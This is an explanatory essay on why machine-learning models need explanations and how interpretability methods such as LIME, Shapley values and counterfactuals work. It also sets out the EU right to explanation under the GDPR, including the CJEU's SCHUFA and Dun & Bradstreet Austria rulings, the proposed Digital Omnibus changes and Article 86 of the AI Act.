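# Why machine-learning models must be explained, and how well current interpretability tools do it

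## What is an explanation of a model, and why is one asked for?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how people can understand what a machine-learning model does and why. Lenders use such models to score applicants, hospitals to estimate risks, and courts to predict who will reoffend, and eventually someone wants reasons for the results. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) traces this wish to early work on expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by specialists. A programmer could have an expert system print the rules it had applied. Machine-learning models are harder to explain because nobody writes their rules.

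A trained model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to past cases. The developer collects cases with known outcomes, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and chooses a family of possible functions. The training algorithm then searches that family for a function g whose outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, writes the result as g ≈ f, where f is the unknown process that generated the data. Because g only approximates f, an explanation of the model may not be true of the world.

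Consider a lender whose model uses three facts about an applicant: low income (A), a short time at the current address (B) and a missed payment (C). Everyone starts at 100 points, and the lender approves at 75 or more. Low income costs 10 points and a missed payment costs 20. A short time at the address costs nothing alone, but low income and a short time at the address together cost a further 20. With each letter equal to 1 where the fact holds and 0 where it does not, the rule is

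score = 100 − 10A − 20C − 20AB.

One applicant has all three facts on her file. She scores 100 − 10 − 20 − 20 = 50, and the lender refuses her.

The rule is a simplified but plausible example. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the company gives interpretability as one reason for that choice, and its inputs include the applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments.

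### Transparent models, black boxes and explanations after the fact

The lender's rule is a transparent model, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to see how it reaches its outputs. Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The lender's rule passes because a person can do its calculations by hand. Lipton also describes two looser senses, in which a model is transparent if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or if people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

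No family of models passes the strict test automatically. A linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights are also easy to misread. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

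A person can see a black box's inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. The usual example is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, each combining numbers from the layer before. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, but reading them does little to explain how the network produces its output. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recall the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move decided the game, and during the match it was unclear why the program had played it. This did no harm in Go, but Samek and colleagues would not accept such a gap in understanding in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

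When nobody can read a model directly, developers use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. It might be a sentence, a picture that highlights parts of the input, a set of similar past cases, or a simple model that imitates the complex one. This lets developers keep the complex model and its accuracy, but the explanation may not match what the model computed. The degree to which it does match is called faithfulness. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose actions and a second learned to put the strategy into words by imitating explanations from human players. The second model's sentences could sound right and still misdescribe the first model's decisions. Lipton notes that people also give misleading explanations, as when admissions officers credited "leadership" for choices that disguised racial or gender discrimination.

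Faithfulness is hard to check because a strange explanation may accurately describe a strange model. Hall simulated data in which four inputs determined the outcome and eight were noise. He trained a complex model on the data and explained single predictions with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. For a case in the middle of the range, the complex model's output was 0.30 and the linear model's was 0.47. For a case near the top, LIME gave the largest contribution to a noise input. Hall could not tell from this alone whether LIME was wrong or the complex model had learned to use that input.

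Explanations also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls an explanation local if it gives the reasons for one decision, such as why a lender rejected an application, and global if it describes the patterns in the model as a whole. The formula above is a complete global explanation of the lender's model, and the line of arithmetic that ends in 50 is a local one.

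Three kinds of method come up again and again:

- Feature attribution assigns each input a number that measures how much it contributed to one output. For the refused applicant it would divide the 50 lost points among her three facts. The best-known way of dividing them, the Shapley value, averages an input's effect over every order in which one could add the inputs.
- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which change in the inputs would have led to a different output: had this fact been otherwise, the lender would have approved.
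- Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, with the aim of describing them in human terms. Its practitioners look at what happens between input and output, where the other two approaches can treat the model as closed.

Saying that a pixel "contributed" to a model's output can mean more than one thing. Samek and colleagues compared two methods on a photograph that a network had correctly labelled as a rooster. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by how steeply the output changes with it, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. It highlighted yellow flowers covering part of the bird, because removing them would make the picture look more like a rooster. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, so that their shares add up to the score, ΣRᵢ = f(x). It highlighted the red comb and wattle. The sensitivity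 scores are correct, but a reader who takes the flowers as the basis for the network's label has misread them.

Saeed and Omlin reviewed 58 papers and found no agreement on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. They propose that explainability provides insights to a targeted audience to fulfil a need. The audience is the useful part of this definition, because whether an explanation is any good depends partly on who receives it. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a model produced an output or how it works in general. An interpretability tool is any method that produces such accounts or shows what a model computes internally.

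### Why people want one

Lipton reviewed the literature in 2016 and found that researchers who called for interpretable models wanted different things from them: trust, hints about cause and effect, reliability under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. In his view, all of these demands arise because training optimises predictive accuracy, while the people who deploy a model also care about things that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, a hiring model should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write the last two as a quantity to maximise.

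He criticizes trust, the most popular of these motives. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, test results provide it and an explanation adds nothing. Trust is a separate reason to want an explanation only if it covers something the tests omit. For example, a model that forecasts crime for police patrols may predict accurately and still perpetuate a cycle of over-policing.

Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same idea more exact by arguing that people need explanations where the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, such as an engineer's doubt about where a missile is, which she can quantify and calculate with. A problem statement is incomplete when nobody has managed to write down something that matters, so no calculation covers it. Their cases include safety, since no one can list every situation in which a complex system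 might fail; ethics, since a lender's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode; and proxies that miss the real goal, such as a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. They see no need for an explanation where errors do little harm, or where long use has already validated the system, as in postcode sorting. They claim only that an explanation makes the effects of these gaps visible, not that it closes them, and someone still has to act on those effects.

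The standard example, which both Lipton and Samek and colleagues retell, comes from Rich Caruana and his co-authors, who in 2015 described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. They had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that had lowered their risk. The pattern would have counted as correct in a test on the old records, but a doctor who saw that the model relied on it would have objected at once.

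The survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) lists four reasons for explaining a model, and the list is still used. The first is to justify a particular outcome, especially an unwelcome one. The second is to control the model by finding flaws before they do damage. The third is to improve it, using what one has learned to build a better model. The fourth is to discover something new from what the model has found in the data.

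Most of these reasons serve one of two purposes, compliance or influence on the model. For compliance, a lender has to show that a refusal rested on lawful grounds, an applicant needs something definite to dispute, and an auditor wants to know whether the model discriminates. This purpose covers justification, Lipton's concern with fair decisions, and the "right to explanation" that many of these papers read into EU data protection law. To influence a model, people learn what it relies on and then change the data, the design or the internal computation. This purpose covers control and improvement, together with the safety cases and the faulty proxies. Some motives serve both purposes, as when a developer who discovers bias in a credit model has to deal with a legal problem and also repair the model.

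This account does not cover every reason for wanting an explanation. It leaves out discovery, because a physicist who studies what a network has learned wants to know about nature and has no complaint about the network. It also leaves out trust, to the extent that trust means only feeling at ease. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, found trust to be a major driver in the 64 papers they reviewed, alongside regulation, fairness, accountability and model validation.

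Explanations are also tested differently when they are used for compliance than when they are used for influence. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might satisfy an official who cannot check it. A developer who relies on the same explanation to change the model will probably find that the change has no effect or the wrong one.

### Who is asking

Four people might want the refusal explained: the applicant, the loan officer who works with the score, the regulator who supervises the lender, and the developer who built the model. Their questions differ. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the builder, who wants to know whether the system works as intended and conforms to equality law, with the person it judges, who wants to know whether the treatment was fair and what she could do differently next time. In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues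 (2019) use the term "inside explanations" for those that help experts with debugging, reliability and validation. They find that systems which answer the experts often fail to give everyone else an explanation that is both true to the model and understandable.

The loan officer has to act on the model's output, and a ranked list of influential variables doesn't give her enough information to do so. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a model with such a list and believe they have been transparent. The people who must act on the output want to know why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, and whether the data are reliable in all conditions, none of which is in the ranking. The regulator has to judge whether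 the system is lawful, which *Compliance of AI Systems* (2025) treats as impossible for an outsider who does not understand how the system reaches its results. A local explanation that suits the applicant is too narrow for the regulator, because one refusal is little evidence about discrimination and she needs to see the pattern over many applicants.

Audiences also differ in their background and in how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a decision at a hospital bedside leaves only moments for an explanation, while someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. Audiences can also have conflicting interests. An applicant who knows exactly how a credit score works can raise it without becoming more likely to repay, so the details that help her most can make the lender's predictions worse. In Lipton's example, she asks for a higher credit limit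 and keeps her spending the same, which improves her debt ratio.

The lender could explain its decision to the woman with 50 points by listing the three facts on her file, ranking them by weight, naming a change that would have got her approved, or giving her the whole formula. Ranking the facts is harder than it looks, because some of the points she lost depend on two facts together. She lost ten points for her income, twenty for the missed payment, and another twenty for the combination of her income and her short time at her address. Someone has to decide how to split those twenty between the two. It isn't even obvious that the short time at her address is a reason for the refusal, since on its own it loses her no points.

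## What does EU data protection law require to be explained?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives rights to the "data subject", the person whom the data describe, and places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If the lender with the three-fact scoring rule does business in the EU, the woman with 50 points is a data subject and the lender is a controller. Lawyers argued for years about whether someone in her position has a right to an explanation of the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law is final, settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about a mobile phone contract.

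### What the regulation provides

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to tell people certain things whether or not they ask. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, for instance on an application form, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. If the controller makes automated decisions, Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require it to disclose this and, "at least in those cases", give "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must also tell the person what the processing means for her and what consequences to expect.

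Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words, but as part of a right of access, so the person can ask whenever she likes. If she asks after a refusal, there is a result to explain that did not exist when she filled in the form. Article 12(1) requires all of this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

Article 22 defines the automated decisions that trigger these duties. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the decision to refuse the woman qualifies if no human took part in it.

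The right has three exceptions. A controller may make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) guarantees the person "at least" the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision.

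An explanation is mentioned only in recital 71, which names the same three safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals create no duties of their own. Much of the scholarly dispute was about how much legal effect that wording could have.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They relied on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and on recital 71. They thought an explanation should at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out which inputs mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely.

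Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in a paper whose title gives its conclusion: *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They drew what amounts to the distinction between global and local explanations. In their reading the GDPR required only a global account of the system, not the reasons for one person's result, and they had an argument for each provision:

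- Article 22(3) omits explanation, and the omission was deliberate. The European Parliament had put an explanation among the binding safeguards in its own draft, and the negotiators moved it to the recital.
- The duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise when the controller collects or obtains the data. No decision exists yet, so the controller can only describe the system.
- Article 15 repeats the wording of the other two, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and the same words should have the same meaning.

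Wachter and her co-authors concluded that the law gives people only a limited "right to be informed". They did not welcome this result, and recommended that legislators add a right to an explanation to Article 22(3).

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that the test should be whether it helps her use her other rights. They also doubted that global and local explanations can be separated. For example, with the lender's formula and her own three facts, the woman could work out where each of her points went, so the global explanation would also give her the local one. Selbst and Powles saw no reason not to call what Articles 13 to 15 provide a "right to explanation".

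The strongest argument against the right to an explanation was that legislators had moved the safeguard from an article to a recital during drafting, presumably for a reason. But that history concerns Article 22 and is much weaker evidence of what a person may learn under Article 15, on which the CJEU eventually based the right.

### When a credit score is the decision

Before the CJEU reached that question, it had to deal with the division of labour in the credit industry, where lenders often buy scores from a separate company. The lender makes the decision but may not know how the score was produced. The scoring company does know, but it can reply that it did not make the decision.

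In case C-634/21, a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. When the applicant asked for information, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to share the information, and the lender does not have it. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

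In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU decided who must give the explanation but not what it must contain. An Austrian case about the required content had been on hold since 2022, awaiting that ruling. When the CJEU asked the Austrian court whether it still needed an answer, the court said it did.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The customer in that case, whom the CJEU calls CK, wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did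 not have to tell her more.

The company lost in October 2019. By then it had given CK a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had forecast her behaviour. If a lender told the woman with 50 points only that it weighted her data equally, she still wouldn't know which facts it held about her, which of them counted against her, or how far she was from approval.

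The decision became final, but CK received no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application, saying that the company had already done enough. She took the matter to the Administrative Court of Vienna. The court noticed that the information the company had disclosed, including the score, showed that CK had very good credit. Yet the operator had received an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The court saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

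To find out what a proper answer would look like, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list for the company to disclose:

- the personal data that it had processed to form each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the exact value that it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the age bands if every age in a band counts alike.

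The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after her own, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court thought that only such a list would allow anyone to verify that the account was consistent and accurate. It asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this disclosure. In such a reference, the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

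### What the Court held

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense differs between the official language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the Spanish and Polish put more stress on importance. The English and German words can mean either valuable or easy to understand. All the versions are equally authentic, and the Court treated their meanings as complementary. It did the same with "logic", which the Czech version renders as "procedure" and the Polish as "principles". The resulting standard requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result.

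The Court gave more weight to the purpose of the right than to the literal meaning of its words. It held at paragraphs 55 and 56 that, where a decision is solely automated, Article 15(1)(h) is mainly meant to let the person use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her view and contest the decision. She cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court read Article 15(1)(h) together with recital 71 and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism functions and the result it produced.

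The ruling resolves the central question in the scholarly dispute, mostly in favour of Selbst and Powles. The explanation must cover the individual result, and its purpose determines what counts as meaningful. Wachter and her co-authors correctly argued that Article 22(3) doesn't contain a right to explanation, but a person no longer needs to rely on that article for one.

The Court held that a controller cannot meet the standard merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It drew on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities that has since become the European Data Protection Board. The guidelines advise controllers to find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and do not require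 them to disclose the full algorithm.

The Court held at paragraph 61 that a model's complexity does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain. The person has to be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how the controller used them. A press release is not binding, but the addition fits the rest of the Court's reasoning, since a list of data alone would hardly explain a procedure. A lender that scores applicants with a neural network therefore has the same duty as one that uses three facts and simple subtraction, although it will find the duty much harder to meet.

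The Court's most practical suggestion is in paragraph 62. For profiling of the kind that CK faced, the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the lender's case, the woman could be told that if her income had not been low, she would have scored 80, above the threshold of 75, and the lender would have approved her. Having no missed payment or a longer stay at her address would each, alone, have brought her score to 70, which is still too low, but together they would have brought it to 90. She can act on this explanation or dispute it without seeing the formula. However, the Court said only that a national court "could" accept such an explanation, and did not make it a requirement or a safe harbour for every controller.

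The Court also dealt with CK's contradictory scores. If the company had not given her the profile it actually sent to the operator, she could obtain it through her right of access, because data that a controller generates about a person are also personal data. If the two results differed, the "meaningful information about the logic involved" would include an explanation of the difference. The company would have to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result, which led to her being refused the contract.

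### When the controller claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been trade secrecy. Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act supported this defence by excluding, as a rule, access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the rights of the person and the company have to be weighed case by case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

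The Court accepted that companies have an interest in secrecy. The right to data protection is not absolute, and under recital 63 trade secrets and software copyright can limit access, though they should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a controller that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the contested information to the data protection authority or the court. That body, and no longer the controller, weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part of it.

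How often this will matter depends on how detailed an explanation has to be. A statement like the one in paragraph 62 reveals little about a model, at least for one applicant, whereas the expert's list would have revealed nearly everything, including the formula and a year of scores.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

The ruling covers automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22(1), which means decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wachter and her co-authors warned in 2017 that controllers might avoid the article by adding token human involvement. To prevent this, the Working Party's guidelines count human involvement only if it is more than a gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

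The SCHUFA judgment narrows the gap, because a score can be the decision even where an employee of the lender formally signs the refusal. This applies only if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, which is a matter of degree. Suppose the loan officer looks at the 50 points, reads the woman's bank statements, and refuses her. The score is probably still the decision if officers overturn one low score in a thousand, but probably not if they overturn one in three. Neither judgment gives a figure or a test for the cases in between. The words "at least in those cases" in Articles 13 to 15 might support a wider duty to explain, but the CJEU did not rule on that. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law, covers some decisions in which people take part.

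It is similarly unclear how general the notices under Articles 13 and 14 may be, because the Court was not asked. The Court regards the notices as forming a whole with the right of access. But a controller that is only collecting data has no result to explain yet, so its notice is necessarily more general than the answer to a later request.

### How can a person check that an explanation is true?

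The CJEU's standard is demanding on its face. A controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. But the person who receives the explanation usually cannot tell whether the controller has met that requirement.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to determine whether the decision was really based on it. It argued that the right of access would otherwise be useless, since any controller could supply incorrect information. The CJEU answered this question together with two others by restating its general standard, and did not include a right to verify the explanation.

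At paragraph 63, the Court discusses accuracy, but only the accuracy of the data. The opening words of Article 15(1) give a person access to her personal data, so she can check whether they are correct. The woman with 50 points can find out that the lender has recorded a missed payment and object that she never missed one. She cannot find out from this whether the lender really subtracted 20 points for it. CK discovered that something was wrong only because the company sent her a very good score, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. If it had sent her a mediocre score and a plausible list of reasons, she would have had no grounds for suspicion.

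An authority or a court is better placed to test an explanation. The GDPR allows data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and binds their staff to professional secrecy. An authority could take the formula and a sample of scores, much as the expert proposed, and test whether they reproduce the disputed result. However, the CJEU gave authorities and courts the task of balancing secrecy against access, and didn't expressly require them to test explanations. Whether they do so anyway will depend on staff and priorities as much as on the law.

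### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify several EU laws on data and technology. One amendment would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The wording appears in the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an early working draft from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate.

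The Commission's version drops the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision. A controller could take such a decision only under one of the three existing conditions: necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent. Because the CJEU already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, this looks largely like a change of wording. The larger change is to the contract condition, where the Commission would add that a decision can be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This would defeat an objection that a rejected loan applicant could make at present, that the lender didn't need to automate the decision because a loan officer could have read her file.

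The Commission presented the change as a gain in legal certainty. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed it. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The right to an explanation would probably survive the change, because the proposal leaves the safeguards in Article 22(3) alone and Article 15(1)(h) would still refer to decisions under Article 22. More companies would be free to make automated decisions, and they would have to explain them.

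The Council's first draft, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* lists both the amendment and its recital as deleted, which would leave Article 22 unchanged. The German news site netzpolitik.org also reported the deletion in *Datenschutz-Reform* and described the draft as a first proposal from Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. A revised draft in May restored the recital with a different emphasis. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the recital now affirmed that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions. In June, the Presidency's list of GDPR simplifications in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) had no entry for Article 22.

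The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Summaries by SCL, an association for technology law, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026) report no change to Article 22. This suggests that the Council kept the current text but does not prove it, because clauses did return during the year. For example, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, a provision on personal data in AI development moved from an article to a recital in May and back to an article in September, after Ireland had taken over the Council presidency.

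A less conspicuous amendment, to Article 12(5), could matter as much to people who want explanations. The article lets a controller refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, and the Commission would extend this to access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might argue that wanting a loan, as most refused applicants do, is such a purpose. The applicant could reply that the CJEU has made contesting the decision the main purpose of the right to an explanation. The Council's February draft replaced the Commission's phrase with an "abusive intention" that the controller has to demonstrate, and Lewis Silkin report that the October position keeps this approach. Their example of abuse is a series of near-identical requests sent solely to cause harm, which is very different from a single question about a refusal.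 EDRi still objected to the February wording and asked for a sentence clarifying that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive for that reason alone.

The February draft also keeps the notices about automated decisions. A proposed exemption would let controllers with a simple and limited relationship to their customers give them less information, but controllers that make decisions under Article 22(1) could not use it.

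None of this is law yet. The Council can start negotiating only when the European Parliament has a position, and Parliament had none when Lewis Silkin published their summary on 10 November 2026. According to an assessment by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. This assessment concerns the package as a whole, not Article 22 specifically. EU leaders want to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

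## What do the EU AI Act and United States credit law require?

If a loan officer studies the woman's file and makes a real decision, the GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't apply, because the decision is not based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a separate right to an explanation for cases like this. The Act is mainly a product-safety law, and most of its duties fall on the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service. Some fall on the "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority. A lender that buys a scoring system is a deployer, and a lender that builds its own is both.

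The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by purpose. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but not systems that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems for hiring, marking exams, deciding on public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance.

The AI Act applies to a scoring rule only if the rule counts as an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The lender's three-fact rule could therefore fall under the Act if a training algorithm derived the points from old loan records, but not if the lender's staff chose them, a distinction the GDPR doesn't make.

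### The right to an explanation in Article 86

A person can demand an explanation under Article 86 if three conditions hold:

- A deployer made a decision about her on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Safety components of critical infrastructure, in point 2 of the annex, do not count.
- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
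- She considers that this has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights, which is close to the purpose the CJEU found in the GDPR's right of access.

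Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) give the most detailed account of Article 86's scope in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The European Parliament added the right to an explanation in June 2023, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had contained anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner trace it at least indirectly to wording Wendehorst had proposed in an earlier opinion for the ministry, so she is interpreting a right she helped to bring about.

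Wendehorst and Dorffner report that the drafters deliberately made Article 86 wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. Many lawyers had thought that Article 22 stopped applying once a person reviewed each case, even if that person tended to accept the machine's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the SCHUFA judgment, which widened Article 22, removed much of the need for a separate right. But they argue that Article 86 must still add something, since one cannot assume that legislators passed a pointless rule. They read it as covering any use of a system's output that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the decision.

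Recital 171 suggests a narrower test, because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Suppose the loan officer gives equal weight to the 50 points, the woman's bank statements and a conversation with her. The score could easily have changed the decision, so on Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading she has a right to an explanation. It is harder to say that the decision was based mainly on the score. The article itself requires only that the decision be made "on the basis of" the output, which favours the wider reading, but a court could use the recital to interpret the article more narrowly.

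Lawyers also disagree about whether the right to an explanation covers systems that are listed in Annex III but exempt from the high-risk label. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators think that an exempt system carries no right to an explanation, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. The objection is that a deployer could then avoid explaining anything by claiming that it had used the system only in a minor role. Wendehorst and Dorffner propose a compromise in which the exemption applies if the provider designed the system to qualify for it, but a deployer cannot invoke it because of how it used a high-risk system. The dispute has little effect on credit applicants, because Article 6(3) also makes a listed system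 high-risk whenever it profiles people, and scoring creditworthiness is profiling.

The deployer may be harder to identify. A lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau might argue that it only received a number and never used the system under its own authority. The CJEU closed a similar gap under the GDPR in the SCHUFA case, but it may not read the AI Act the same way.

### When Article 86 gives way to other law

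Article 86(2) allows EU law, or national law that complies with it, to restrict the right or make exceptions. Under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

For a fully automated refusal, the woman would therefore rely on the GDPR. But the two rights do not overlap completely. The GDPR requires the controller to explain how it used her personal data to reach the result, while Article 86 covers the whole decision, including the part people played in it. If the officer refused her because of the score and a recent overdraft, both are presumably main elements of the decision, even though the overdraft was not an input to the model.

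For consumer loans, Article 86 may add little to the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have to apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 of the directive entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. The right therefore applies even if a loan officer also takes part. The woman could also ask the lender to review its decision, which Article 86 does not offer. The directive does not cover applicants for jobs, benefits or life insurance, who will depend more on Article 86.

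### Where the deployer gets its information

A lender that bought its scoring system may know little about how the system works. Article 13 of the EU AI Act is meant to address this by requiring providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output.

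The words "where applicable" suggest that a provider need not build in a tool that explains individual outputs. The provider must still meet the general standard of transparency, but the Act does not specify how much understanding is enough. Instructions are also necessarily global, because a provider writes them before anyone has applied for a loan. The lender might learn from them that a missed payment lowers the score, but not why this woman got 50. To explain her result, the lender needs the formula, a tool that works on single cases, or an answer from the provider.

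Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing its use can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as one thing to take into account. Article 26(2) requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act largely assumes that explanations help these people, but whether they do is an empirical question.

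Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, because an applicant is unlikely to ask about a system she has never heard of. Recital 93 adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions involved, and mention the right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree with critics that Article 86 would have been better placed beside this article, with the deployer's other main duties, than in a chapter on enforcement.

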